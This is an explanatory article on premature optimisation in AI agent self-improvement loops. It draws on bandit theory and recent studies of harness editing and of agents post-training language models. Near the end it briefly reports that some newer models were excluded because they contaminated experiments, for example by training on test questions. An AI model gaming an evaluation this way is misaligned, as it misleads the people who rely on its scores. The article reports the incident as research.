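# The cost of premature optimisation in agent self-improvement loops

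## How an agent revises itself and what an early revision can cost

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it open files, run commands and call other software, step by step, until it marks the task as finished. Engineers call everything around the model (prompts, tools, memory and control code) the harness, or the scaffold. In a self-improvement loop, the agent or a second model rewrites parts of the harness based on how earlier tasks went, and the agent uses the new version for later tasks. Some loops also retrain the model.

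Such loops can improve an agent's performance. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a post by the makers of one such system, reports a rise from 69.7 to 77.0 on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the model unchanged. But an agent can also adopt a change after a few good results when more testing would have shown that the change did harm or that a rival change was better. Premature optimisation here means adopting a revision on evidence too thin or too unrepresentative to support it.

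### One round of the loop

A coding agent that fixes bugs might also be allowed to edit its own system prompt, the instructions the model reads at the start of every task. The current version of the agent is called the incumbent. At the start of a round, the incumbent tries to fix, say, 50 bugs with automatic tests that grade each attempt as a pass or a fail, and it solves 25. Each attempt also produces a trace, a record of every command and reply.

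A person or a program then has to read the traces. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, warn that a single failed run mixes random slips, such as a one-off timeout, with real faults in the harness. An optimiser that reflects on one failure at a time therefore tends to add rules against problems that never occurred. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, address this by grouping failures first. Two failed runs go into the same group only if the grader rejected them for the same reason, the agent's behaviour contributed to the failure in the same way, and both runs showed the same underlying habit.

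Suppose that in 9 of the 25 failures the agent stopped without running the tests. The proposer, the part of the loop that writes new versions, drafts a candidate by adding a line to the old prompt that tells the agent to run the tests before it finishes. In Self-Harness, the proposer is the same model that does the tasks, and it writes several candidates per round, each a narrow edit aimed at one kind of failure.

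The candidate attempts the same 50 bugs and solves 27, compared with the incumbent's 25. A rule called a gate then decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The Self-Harness gate compares pass rates on two separate groups of tasks and accepts a candidate if at least one rate rose, by any amount, and neither fell. Stricter gates also test whether luck could explain the difference. If the gate accepts the candidate, the loop commits, meaning the candidate becomes the incumbent and its traces supply the evidence for the next round. Otherwise, the incumbent stays and the loop logs the rejected edit.

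The 50 bugs form the development set, the tasks whose scores steer the loop. Testing whether the agent has really improved requires a held-out set of tasks, which are kept out of the loop and used only to measure the result. Zhang and colleagues call the second of their two groups "held-out" because the proposer never reads its traces, but the group's pass rates help decide which edits survive, so strictly speaking it belongs to the development set. Shah and Kathrotia define the goal as the highest expected success over all the tasks the agent may face, within a limit on running costs. They contrast this with the highest score on a small development set, which is what a loop can actually compute.

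### What can change, and for how long

The prompt is only one of the parts an agent can revise. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It distinguishes both from the working state of a single task, such as intermediate plans and short-term notes. This state usually disappears when the task ends, so a bad plan usually affects only that task. The paper's formal definition of self-improvement covers only changes that last longer.

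How many tasks a lasting change affects depends on which part of the agent it alters. A line in the system prompt affects every task until someone deletes it. A memory entry matters only when the agent retrieves it, and a new tool only when the agent calls it. Control code, such as the code that limits how many steps the agent may take, affects every task. If the agent does its own editing, a change to this code can also affect later revisions. For example, a version that has broken its own file editor cannot repair itself.

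Weight updates are slower, more expensive and harder to undo than scaffold edits, and they affect all of an agent's behaviour. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that most systems revise one component and freeze the rest. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) revise both in *SIA*, where a supervising model chooses at each step whether to edit the scaffold or train the weights. On a test of sorting Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges, scaffold edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0% before progress stalled, and weight training then raised it to 70.1%.

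Deleting a line from a prompt restores the old text, but it does not remove the memories the agent stored or the further edits the proposer wrote while the line was in place.

### From proofs to test scores

The idea of machines that rewrite themselves predates language models. In the 1990s, as Ren and colleagues recount, Jürgen Schmidhuber and co-workers developed a "success-story algorithm", which backtracked and undid earlier self-modifications to keep long-term reward accelerating. Schmidhuber (2003) went further in *Gödel Machines*, which describes a machine that rewrites its code only after proving, from axioms about its hardware, environment and goal, that the rewrite will bring more reward than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so, by Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a rewrite that passes is worth more than waiting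 for another one.

Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical agent, because its success depends on how a particular model reacts to a particular prompt or tool. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers turned to trial and error. Reflexion (2023) had agents write comments on their own mistakes for use in later attempts, and by 2025 coding agents were rewriting their own source code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports that one such agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the name of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaced the proof with benchmark scores. Its agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on the same benchmark in 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent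 as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the focus has shifted since 2026 to the whole harness, with additions such as banks of candidates and validation gates.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that rewriting now is better than waiting. Systems that replaced proofs with scores dropped the comparison with waiting. A gate like the one in Self-Harness compares a candidate only with the current version, and doesn't account for what another fifty tasks might reveal.

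### When a commit is premature

A commit is premature if, at the time of the decision, the expected value of waiting for more evidence exceeds the expected delay cost, with both measured in a common unit such as solved tasks. The value of waiting is the expected gain from choosing with the extra results rather than choosing now. The delay cost covers the expense of the extra tests and any improvement users go without in the meantime.

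Suppose that after the score of 27 to 25 there is a 60% chance that the new line raises the agent's true success rate by 5 points, and a 40% chance that it lowers it by 5. If the agent has 1,000 tasks ahead, committing now gains 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 solved tasks on average. With a further test that was always right, the loop would commit only if the line helped, for an average gain of 0.6 × 50 = 30 tasks, 20 more than committing now. A more realistic test, right four times in five, leads to a correct commit with probability 0.48 and a wrong one with probability 0.08. The average gain is then 20 tasks, 10 more than committing now. If running this test means solving 5 fewer tasks, committing now is premature. With only 100 tasks ahead, the test would add just 1 solved task on average, fewer than the 5 lost by running it, so committing now is sensible.

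A premature commit may still turn out well by luck. A false commit is one that does not improve true performance, and it may not have been premature if more testing would have required too many resources.

For adding up losses over a whole run, the usual measure is regret. It comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs and takes its name from slot machines. Here each version of the agent is an option, and each solved task pays 1. In the definition that Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives, regret after T tasks is

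R(T) = T × m − Σ m(t), with the sum running over tasks t = 1 to T,

where m is the true success rate of the best version and m(t) is that of the version in use on task t. An agent that spends 200 tasks on a 50% version and 800 on a 55% version, when a 60% version was available throughout, has a regret of 600 − (100 + 440) = 60 solved tasks. The basic model assumes a fixed list of options whose payoffs do not depend on earlier choices. A self-revising agent strains both assumptions, since it writes new versions as it goes and its choices can change which tasks it attempts.

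### Four costs of committing early

The most obvious risk of revising early is that the agent gets worse. Suppose the current version's true success rate is 50% and the revision's is 46%. If each tries 50 tasks, and each attempt is an independent draw, the revision will score higher about three times in ten. If the loop then adopts it, the agent will solve, on average, 40 fewer of the next 1,000 tasks. Scores in real runs vary by far more than this four-point gap. The agent built by Robeyns and colleagues scored 44% at iteration 12, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. It was tested on only 50 questions, so chance alone gives a score near 44% a standard deviation of up to 7 points. A single score is therefore weak evidence of whether a small edit helped.

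A loop gets no further evidence about an option it has dropped, whereas a bad version in daily use keeps producing evidence that it is bad. If a loop tests two candidates on ten tasks each, A with a true success rate of 55% and B with 60%, A wins about a third of the time. Suppose the loop then commits to A and deletes B. This is not a false commit, because A beats the 50% incumbent and solves 50 more of the next 1,000 tasks, but B would have solved 100 more than the incumbent. The missing 50 never show up in any log because, as Slivkins points out, an algorithm that always makes the same choice cannot learn that another is better. Some systems keep an archive of old versions for this reason.

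A change can also distort the evidence that comes after it. Suppose 20 of every 100 incoming bugs involve a database, and the agent fixes 40% of those and 60% of the others, for a total of 56. After two early failures on database bugs, the proposer adds a line telling the agent to hand such bugs back. The agent now attempts 80 bugs and fixes 48. Its success rate on the bugs it attempts has risen from 56% to 60%, but it fixes eight fewer bugs per hundred received. Because the agent no longer attempts database bugs, its later traces cannot reveal the mistake. Rerunning a fixed development set would reveal it, but not every agent has one. The thesis *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents that see each task only once, as a model of deployments where retries may be impossible.

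Robeyns and colleagues spent about 7,000 dollars in model fees to run and test 15 iterations, or some 470 dollars each. They found that early ideas led to later variations on the same theme, and that a poor start, such as too much focus on caching open files, often lowered the quality of what followed. If five of the 15 iterations refine an idea that a longer first test would have ruled out, about 2,300 dollars is wasted. Shah and Kathrotia note that a harness that is cheaper to run recovers its search cost only after a break-even number of tasks. In the run by Robeyns and colleagues, the average cost per problem fell from 1.91 to 1.70 dollars, so it would take about 33,000 tasks to recover the 7,000 dollars, not counting the value of the higher success rate.

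For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues limited their testing on SWE-bench by doing it in stages. Every new version got 10 tasks to check that it could still edit code, and those that passed got 50 more. Only versions that solved over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranked in the top two went on to another 140.

### Gains lost by waiting

Caution has a price as well. If a candidate truly solves 60% of tasks and the incumbent 50%, every 100 tasks that the incumbent handles while testing drags on cost 10 solved tasks. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, work out the balance for marketers who try two versions of, say, an email on part of a mailing list and then send the better one to everybody else. A longer test makes the choice surer. It also leaves fewer people to benefit, and more of them will have received the worse version along the way. If responses follow a normal distribution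 and neither version is the favourite beforehand, the most profitable number of people to test on each version is

n = √(Nk/4 + (3k/4)²) − 3k/4, with k = (s/σ)²,

where N is the size of the whole list, s is the spread of individual responses, and σ is the spread that the marketer expects in the true averages of different versions.

The formula applies roughly to an agent that solves about half its tasks (s = 0.5) and whose versions have true success rates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (σ = 0.05), which makes k 100. If the agent will handle 1,000 tasks in total, each version should be tested on 100 of them; if it will handle 10,000, on about 430. Ten times as many tasks therefore justify a little over four times as much testing, so committing after 100 tasks per version can be well timed for a short-lived agent but premature for a long-lived one. The calculation covers a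 single choice between two fixed versions, with tests that use up live tasks. Tests on a development set use computing time instead, so the right amount of testing depends on the price of that time. Feit and Berman also show that the wrong choice is most likely when the two versions are nearly equal, and therefore when it does the least damage.

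## Why backing the early leader can shut out a better option

The simplest way to choose between versions of an agent is to keep using the one with the best results so far. Computer scientists call this the greedy rule. It requires very little testing, but unlucky early results can rule out the best version permanently.

In bandit terms, the agent has K versions, called arms, and uses one for each of T tasks. In the basic model that Slivkins sets out, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and the agent sees only the reward from the arm it used.

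### One unlucky trial

Suppose version A solves 70% of tasks and version B solves 60%. The agent tries each version on one task, then always uses the one with the higher average. There is an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that A fails its task and B solves its task. A's average is then 0, and B's stays above 0 however many later tasks it fails, so the agent never tries A again.

Each task that goes to B instead of A reduces the number of solved tasks by 0.1 on average, so this one piece of bad luck adds 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 to the expected regret per task. The agent therefore solves about 18 fewer tasks over 1,000 tasks and 180 fewer over 10,000. The true loss is higher because the agent can also end up with B in other ways. If both versions fail at first, which happens with probability 0.12, the agent settles on whichever solves a task first, which is B in 6 cases out of 13.

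Regret is called linear when it grows in proportion to the number of tasks, which is the fastest it can grow. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives a similar example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, in which the greedy rule shuts out the better arm with a probability of at least 0.01. Each such failure loses 0.8 per round, so the expected loss is at least 0.008 per round. That figure is less than half the loss in the case of A and B, even though the gap is eight times as wide, because a version that is only slightly better is much more likely to be shut out by chance.

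Longer trials make it less likely that agents will abandon a good option early, but they don't rule it out. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) proves that when agents learn in episodes, there is a constant probability that they give up on a good arm after a few plays, before they find out that it is good. Regret then still grows linearly.

### How long to test before committing

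A more careful agent tests each version m times and then uses the winner for all remaining tasks. Researchers call this explore-then-commit. One example is a gate that runs the incumbent and a candidate on 50 tasks each and deletes the loser.

To see what the method costs, let Δ be the gap between the two true success rates. The test uses the worse version m times, which costs mΔ. After that, T − 2m tasks remain, and each costs Δ if the worse version won the test. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. It bounds the chance that an average of independent results lands far from its expected value. For the difference between two averages of m results, each result lying between 0 and 1, the chance of an error of Δ or more in a given direction is at most exp(−mΔ²). The worse version can only win if such an error occurs, so

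regret ≤ mΔ + (T − 2m)Δ·exp(−mΔ²).

A longer test raises the first term and lowers the second. If T is much larger than m, the sum is smallest when exp(−mΔ²) = 1/(TΔ²), which gives

m = log(TΔ²)/Δ², using the natural logarithm.

With Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, m is log(100)/0.01, or about 460. The bound is then about 55 solved tasks, 46 of which come from the test. This bound is loose because Hoeffding's inequality covers every kind of reward between 0 and 1. For A and B, a normal approximation puts the best m near 260 and the expected regret near 34. With 50 trials each, A would score lower than B about one time in eight, and the expected regret over 10,000 tasks would be about 150.

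The right m depends on the gap, which nobody knows before the test. Over 10,000 tasks, the formula gives 76 trials of each version for a gap of 0.3, about 1,290 for 0.05 and about 3,470 for 0.02. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) calls fixed-length tests "hopeless" when the gap is unknown, because no single length keeps regret logarithmic in T for every gap.

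*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a weaker guarantee that holds whatever the gap is. If m = T^(2/3), regret grows more slowly than T. Slivkins derives the rate by balancing the regret from testing against the regret from choosing the wrong version. After N trials of each version, the estimates are off by roughly √(log T/N), so a wrong choice adds at most about that much regret per task. The sum N + T·√(log T/N) is smallest when N is close to T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, and regret then grows at the same rate. In the worst case, no test whose length is fixed in advance can do substantially better.

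An agent can avoid guessing the gap by using the results so far to decide when to stop testing. Garivier and colleagues analyse a rule for normally distributed rewards with variance 1. It alternates between two versions and stops once their averages differ by more than √(4·log(T/2n)/n), where n is the number of trials of each. The larger the gap, the sooner the test ends. The table gives the long-run regret they derive for different methods, as a multiple of log(T)/Δ.

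| Method | Gap known | Gap unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a fixed time, then commit | 4 | no suitable length |
| Test until the lead is large enough, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Keep choosing task by task | 1/2 | 2 |

Committing permanently doubles the regret, even when the agent chooses the moment well, because it can no longer react if the winner's later results are disappointing. The algorithm in *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) removes this penalty. After a first test and a first commitment, it tests the rejected arm again, since sampling error may have made the better arm lose, and only then commits permanently. In an agent loop, this would mean keeping a replaced version and testing it again later, when the new version has a longer record to compare it with.

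### Rules that keep testing

Instead of separating testing from use, an algorithm can give uncertain versions extra credit. The upper confidence bound rule known as UCB1 chooses the version with the highest value of

average + √(2·log T/n),

where n is the number of times the agent has used that version. For T = 10,000, the added term is 4.29 after one trial and 3.03 after two. After the unlucky start described above, A's value is 4.29 and B's is 5.29, so B gets the next task. Even if B solves it, B's value drops to 4.03 and the agent goes back to A.

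A rough calculation that ignores chance suggests UCB1 would give B about 880 of the 10,000 tasks, for a regret of 88. That is more than the 34 of a well-tuned test but less than half the greedy rule's 180, and UCB1 can be run without knowing the gap. A related method, successive elimination, tries all remaining versions equally often and drops one only when the top of its confidence interval is below the bottom of another's. Dropping a version permanently can therefore still keep regret low, provided the evidence against it is strong enough.

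Thompson sampling makes the choice partly random. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each version's success rate, draws one value from each, and uses the version with the highest draw. If it starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, after A's failure and B's success it still has a 1/6 chance of picking A for the next task. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the method's regret grows logarithmically, with the best possible constant. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents that run machine-learning experiments. When such an agent keeps hitting the same error, it returns to the point where the error first appeared and uses Thompson sampling to choose among the alternative pieces of code there.

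In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on how much testing is unavoidable. If a rule's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, the number of tasks, on every problem, then in the long run the rule must use each inferior version at least about log(T)/KL times. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two success rates apart. For rates of 0.6 and 0.7 it is 0.0226, so over 10,000 tasks the rule must give B about 408 and solves about 41 fewer tasks as a result. The well-tuned test loses fewer than 41 only because whoever set its length already knew the gap between the rates.

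Allocation rules can gain even less in short runs. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) covers rules that, on any problem, use the best arm at least as often as random choice would. In a run of T rounds with K arms, such rules must give an inferior arm about T/K rounds while T is at most of the order of 1/KL. For A and B, 1/KL is about 44, so no rule of this kind can do much better than an even split over the first few dozen tasks.

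The hardest gaps are those just too small to detect. Detecting a difference of Δ between two success rates takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials, so T tasks spread over K versions are too few to detect a gap of about √(K/T). Losing that much on every task adds up to a regret of about √(KT), and Slivkins proves that every algorithm has at least this order of regret on some problem. UCB1 and successive elimination come within a logarithmic factor of this bound. If the number of tasks rises a hundredfold, their worst-case regret rises about tenfold, compared with about 22-fold for a fixed-length test and a hundredfold for the greedy rule.

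### Decoys

Versions of an agent are often related, so results for one may be evidence about another. This evidence sometimes keeps the greedy rule from staying with the worse version. Suppose a developer knows that one of two versions, A and B, solves 70% of tasks and the other solves 60%, but not which is which. A developer stuck with B would eventually see that it solves 60%, infer that A must solve 70%, and switch.

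Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this kind of self-correction happens. Their greedy algorithm starts with a known list of possible models, each assigning a success rate to every option. In each round it finds the model that best fits all the results so far and uses that model's top-ranked option. They call a problem self-identifiable if knowing the exact success rate of any inferior option is enough to prove that it is inferior. If a problem is not self-identifiable, it has a decoy, which is a wrong model that ranks an inferior option first and correctly predicts that option's success rate.

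For example, suppose a prompt can include either, both or neither of two optional lines, and the developer knows that the lines' effects are added to a base rate of 50%. In truth, line 1 adds 15 points when present and subtracts 15 when absent, while line 2 adds or subtracts 5 in the same way. In the decoy model, line 1 adds or subtracts only 5 points, and line 2 subtracts 5 when present and adds 5 when absent.

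| Prompt | True success rate | Rate in the decoy model |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines | 70% | 50% |
| Line 1 only | 60% | 60% |
| Line 2 only | 40% | 40% |
| Neither line | 30% | 50% |

If the prompt with both lines does badly in its first trials, the decoy model may fit the data best. The agent then uses line 1 alone and solves 60% of its tasks, as the decoy model predicts. Further tasks with that prompt can never expose the error, because both models predict the same success rate for it. Only another trial of the full prompt would help, but the greedy rule won't select that prompt.

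Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret grows at most logarithmically if the problem is self-identifiable. If a decoy exists and the algorithm starts with one trial per option, there is a positive probability that it chooses the decoy's best option forever, so expected regret is linear. Their proof combines two independent events: the first trials of the other options happen to match the decoy's predictions, and the running average of the decoy's best option stays close to its true rate forever.

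The theorem shows how regret grows, but gives little indication of how large the loss is. It guarantees only a probability of exp(−O(K/Γ²)) of getting stuck, where Γ is the smallest difference between the decoy and another model at any option where they disagree. With four versions and a Γ of 0.1, K/Γ² is 400, so the guaranteed probability is negligible. The actual probability can be far higher, as with the 18% for A and B.

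Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all problems where rewards are linear in an option's features, as in the example of the two prompt lines. The same holds where rewards follow a polynomial, or where the only known structure is that similar options have similar rewards. They also show that on self-identifiable problems, any algorithm succeeds if it stops using options it has already proved inferior, so the greedy rule works in the long run only on easy problems.

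### The case for greed

The long-run growth of regret matters less to an agent that will handle a limited number of tasks. In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) split the greedy rule's regret into a loss from permanent lock-in, which grows with the number of tasks T, and a one-off loss from trying inferior options before dropping them. They make lock-in rarer by giving every option imaginary successes at the start. In the simplest form, the agent uses the version with the highest value of (successes + α)/trials, where α is the number of imaginary successes. An unlucky first result then counts for less, and the effect of α shrinks as real trials accumulate.

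For two versions, their approximation puts the probability of permanent lock-in on the worse one at

½·exp(−2αΔ/(p(1 − p))),

where p is the success rate of the better one, and the one-off cost at about α solved tasks. For A and B with α = 6.5, the probability is about 0.001. Over 10,000 tasks, that means an expected loss of about 1 solved task from lock-in plus 6.5 from early trials. For a million tasks, the best α is only about 11. For fewer than about 21 tasks it is zero, which is the plain greedy rule.

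These settings rely on knowing the success rates, as the best length for explore-then-commit did. Zhou and colleagues also give versions that need neither the rates nor the number of tasks, and in their simulations the calibrated rules matched or beat Thompson sampling. The modified rule still has linear regret in the long run, but that regret can grow too slowly to matter within an agent's lifetime.

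Greedy selection is also easier to defend when many options are good. If ten versions each solve 70% of tasks, the chance that all ten fail their first trial is about six in a million, so losing a few of them does little harm. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) study problems with at least √T arms, where T is the number of trials. In their simulations, the greedy rule beat upper confidence bound rules, which spent too long on inferior arms. For success-or-failure rewards, they prove that the greedy rule has near-optimal regret if it first narrows the field to a random subset of about √T arms.

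Few agent loops produce enough versions to reach the √T threshold, where T is the number of tasks the agent will handle. The coding agent by Robeyns and colleagues went through 15 iterations, which is enough only if it will handle at most 225 tasks. The 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine would be enough for 6,400 tasks. Bayati and colleagues also assume that each arm's quality is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that a fair share of arms are close to perfect. Successive edits of one harness are not independent, because each starts from an earlier version.

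Jedor and colleagues drop the assumption of random draws and prove a bound that depends on N, the number of arms within ε of the best. One of its terms is T·exp(−Nε²/2). For ε = 0.1, this term falls below 1% of T only when about 920 arms lie within 10 points of the best. This guarantee is much weaker than the simulation results, in which greedy choice did well with far fewer arms.

Variety among tasks can also substitute for deliberate exploration. If an agent chooses a version for each task separately, based on features such as the programming language or the length of the bug report, a version that trails overall may still look best for database bugs. The agent then keeps using it and gathering evidence about it. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, prove a result of this kind for rewards that depend linearly on features. Even if an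 adversary chooses the features, small random disturbances to them are enough to limit the growth of greedy regret to about √T.

This holds without any initial data if all options share one set of weights. If each option has its own weights, which better matches agent versions with different strengths, the greedy rule must start with a number of trials of every option. Kannan and colleagues show that without these trials, regret can still be linear with constant probability. A gate that picks a single version for all tasks doesn't benefit at all, because it never uses the features to choose.

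### Versions written one after another

A self-revising agent, unlike a bandit algorithm, has no fixed list of arms. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) writes each revision as a′ ← Φ(a, E), where an editing process Φ takes a parent version a and a record E of the parent's own attempts, and produces a new version a′. A version's value is its expected success on a random task, which fits the bandit model well as long as the mix of tasks and the agent's underlying model stay the same. But the choice of parent also determines which later versions will exist.

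This makes the loss from lock-in larger than the usual measure of regret suggests. Suppose version A solves 70% of tasks and version B solves 60%, and one round of editing would add 5 points to either. If the loop drops A after an unlucky trial and edits B instead, B's successor solves 65%. That is 5 points below A, the best version written, but 10 points below the 75% that A's successor would have reached. An agent that kept a copy of A can go back to it, but it would still have to write A's successors.

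A loop can account for this by judging a version partly by its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* describes an earlier system that chooses which version to test next by Thompson sampling on each version's own results. The system chooses which version to edit next using the results of each version's clade, which is the version and all its descendants. A mediocre version can then keep producing new candidates if its descendants do well.

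A proposer that reads past results can also act as a greedy learner. In the example of the two prompt lines, if the full prompt fails early, the proposer might treat line 2 as harmful and stop writing candidates that contain it. An upper confidence bound rule at the gate would not help, since it can only explore existing versions. The loop therefore has to explore at the proposal stage too, for instance by occasionally retesting rejected edits.

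Existing methods mostly explore by varying the parent, the version they edit. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that selection rules often combine scores with novelty or family history and need not keep a single winner. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the chance of choosing a version as the next parent includes a factor of (1 + v)^(−η), where v is the number of earlier visits and η sets how strongly those visits reduce the chance. With η = 1, a version with three visits is a quarter as likely to be chosen as an otherwise equal one with none. This spreads the editing over more parents, but a proposer with a fixed belief about line 2 could still make the same kind of edit to each.

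Unlike a bandit algorithm, a self-revising agent with a development set can learn about an alternative without giving up a live task, because it can run any version it has kept on any task. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that following the leader is enough when an algorithm can work out what every option would have earned on each past case. In stock control, for example, a record of past demand shows how any order size would have done. If an agent scored both A and B on every task, a normal approximation suggests that following the leader would lose only two or three solved tasks in total, because later scores would soon correct for an unlucky start by A.

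Finding out how another version of an agent would have done means paying to run it. A loop that saves money by testing only the incumbent and the newest candidate, like the bandit algorithm, gets no new evidence about the options it has dropped. Scores on a development set are also less trustworthy than bandit rewards if the proposer has read the results on the same tasks, because it may have fitted the candidate to them. The basic bandit model ignores any harm from switching, but changing an agent's version can disrupt memories and tools built around the old one.

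## Agents that settle on one strategy, and searches that keep several

Unlike a bandit algorithm, which gets stuck because of an explicit rule, an agent built on a language model has no written rule for when to drop one approach and try another, so researchers have to study what it does. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 runs in which agents post-trained a language model, meaning they took a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and trained it further to solve problems. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the score of one of four small models on one of seven benchmarks.

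### Tuning without changing course

Lim and colleagues define a strategy as a choice of training algorithm, data source and sequence of training stages. They count everything else, such as learning rates, data formats and bug fixes, as execution. The usual algorithm is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning instead samples the model's own answers and rewards the good ones. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small add-on.

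Let V(s, x) be the score from strategy s with execution x, V\*(s) the best score that any execution of s can reach, and V\* the best score over all strategies. If an agent keeps its first strategy s₁ throughout and its best result is V(τ), its shortfall is

V\* − V(τ) = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V(τ)].

The left-hand bracket is the strategy gap, and the right-hand bracket is the execution gap. Suppose fine-tuning could reach 65%, reinforcement learning could reach 80%, and an agent that chose fine-tuning has reached 50%. Better tuning can recover 15 of the missing 30 points, but choosing fine-tuning put the other 15 out of reach. In a real run nobody knows V\* or V\*(s₁), so it is hard to tell which gap a disappointing score reflects.

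Agents were good at execution, repairing failures and improving on the base model on every benchmark, but they changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments (2.1%). Of these changes, 38 were to the data source, 35 to the algorithm and one to the training stages. The true rate may be a little higher, because the origin of the data could be identified from the logs for fewer than half of the supervised experiments. Among the 1,401 pairs where the origin was known, the data source changed in 2.7%. The algorithm changed in just 16 runs, and 15 of the 35 changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning.

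The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. The table shows each harness's most common first strategy among the 814 runs where the researchers could identify one.

| Harness | Most common first strategy | Later changes of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full fine-tuning (71.9%) | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
| Codex CLI | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (89.5%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
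| OpenCode | Full fine-tuning (66.4%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

Claude Code chose full fine-tuning more often than Codex CLI did, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning less often, in all 28 combinations of benchmark and base model.

### Advice to switch

An agent might stay with a failing strategy because it lacks the experience to recognise the failure. Lim and colleagues therefore gave Claude Code three aids: a journal of its experiments, a library of training know-how, and a second agent that examined each trained model and suggested improvements. They tested it on GSM8K (school-level maths problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AIME 2025 (30 competition maths problems). With the aids, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and its developer's post-trained version, compared with 48.6% without them.

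The gain came from better execution. In one run per benchmark, the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. The 21 include repeats, so the agent rejected a few pieces of advice many times rather than 21 different ones. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 rounds and once wrote "ABANDON FURTHER SFT" (supervised fine-tuning). The agent wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it, and trained 14 fine-tuned variants instead.

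Giving the agent more compute for its own reasoning didn't change its strategy either. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens the agent used, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points.

To test whether a better strategy had been available, the researchers restarted three finished runs, each from a model saved partway through. They told the agent to switch to a named alternative and gave it no more time than the original run had left. In a separate restart from the same point, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative.

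| Benchmark | Original run | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.76% | 48.0% (on 150 problems) | 65.20% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The agent could carry out the new strategy, gaining up to 17.44 points. But when it was only asked to reconsider, it kept supervised fine-tuning every time. A general reminder to keep an open mind is therefore unlikely to be enough.

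The 17.44 points are weaker evidence of a strategy gap than they seem. Three other runs with the same aids and no instruction to switch averaged 77.3% on GSM8K and 62.8% on HumanEval. The GSM8K run was therefore unusually poor, and switching improved it but left it below the average. Executing the original strategy better might have improved it as much. The researchers also chose the restart points and the alternatives in hindsight, after the runs had ended.

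All these interventions used only Claude Opus 4.6, though the comparison runs without aids also included GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2. Lim and colleagues left out the newer models Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 because, in preliminary trials, they either gave very uneven results or contaminated the experiment, for example by training on test questions. Fable 5's best HumanEval run reached 54.3%, against an average of 32.0% for Opus 4.6, but in another run it spent about 72% of the time diagnosing slow training. Whether newer models change strategy more readily is an open question.

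### Habit or early evidence?

In the bandit examples, an unlucky first result eliminated the better version. The post-training agents chose a strategy before they had any results, so early evidence cannot explain the choice. It looks more like a habit that the agent brings to every task. The habit may come from the language model, the harness or both. GLM-5.2 running inside Claude Code used full fine-tuning in all 24 of its successful training runs, as Claude models usually do there. That would fit a habit set by the harness, though GLM-5.2 may have the same habit as the Claude models regardless of the harness.

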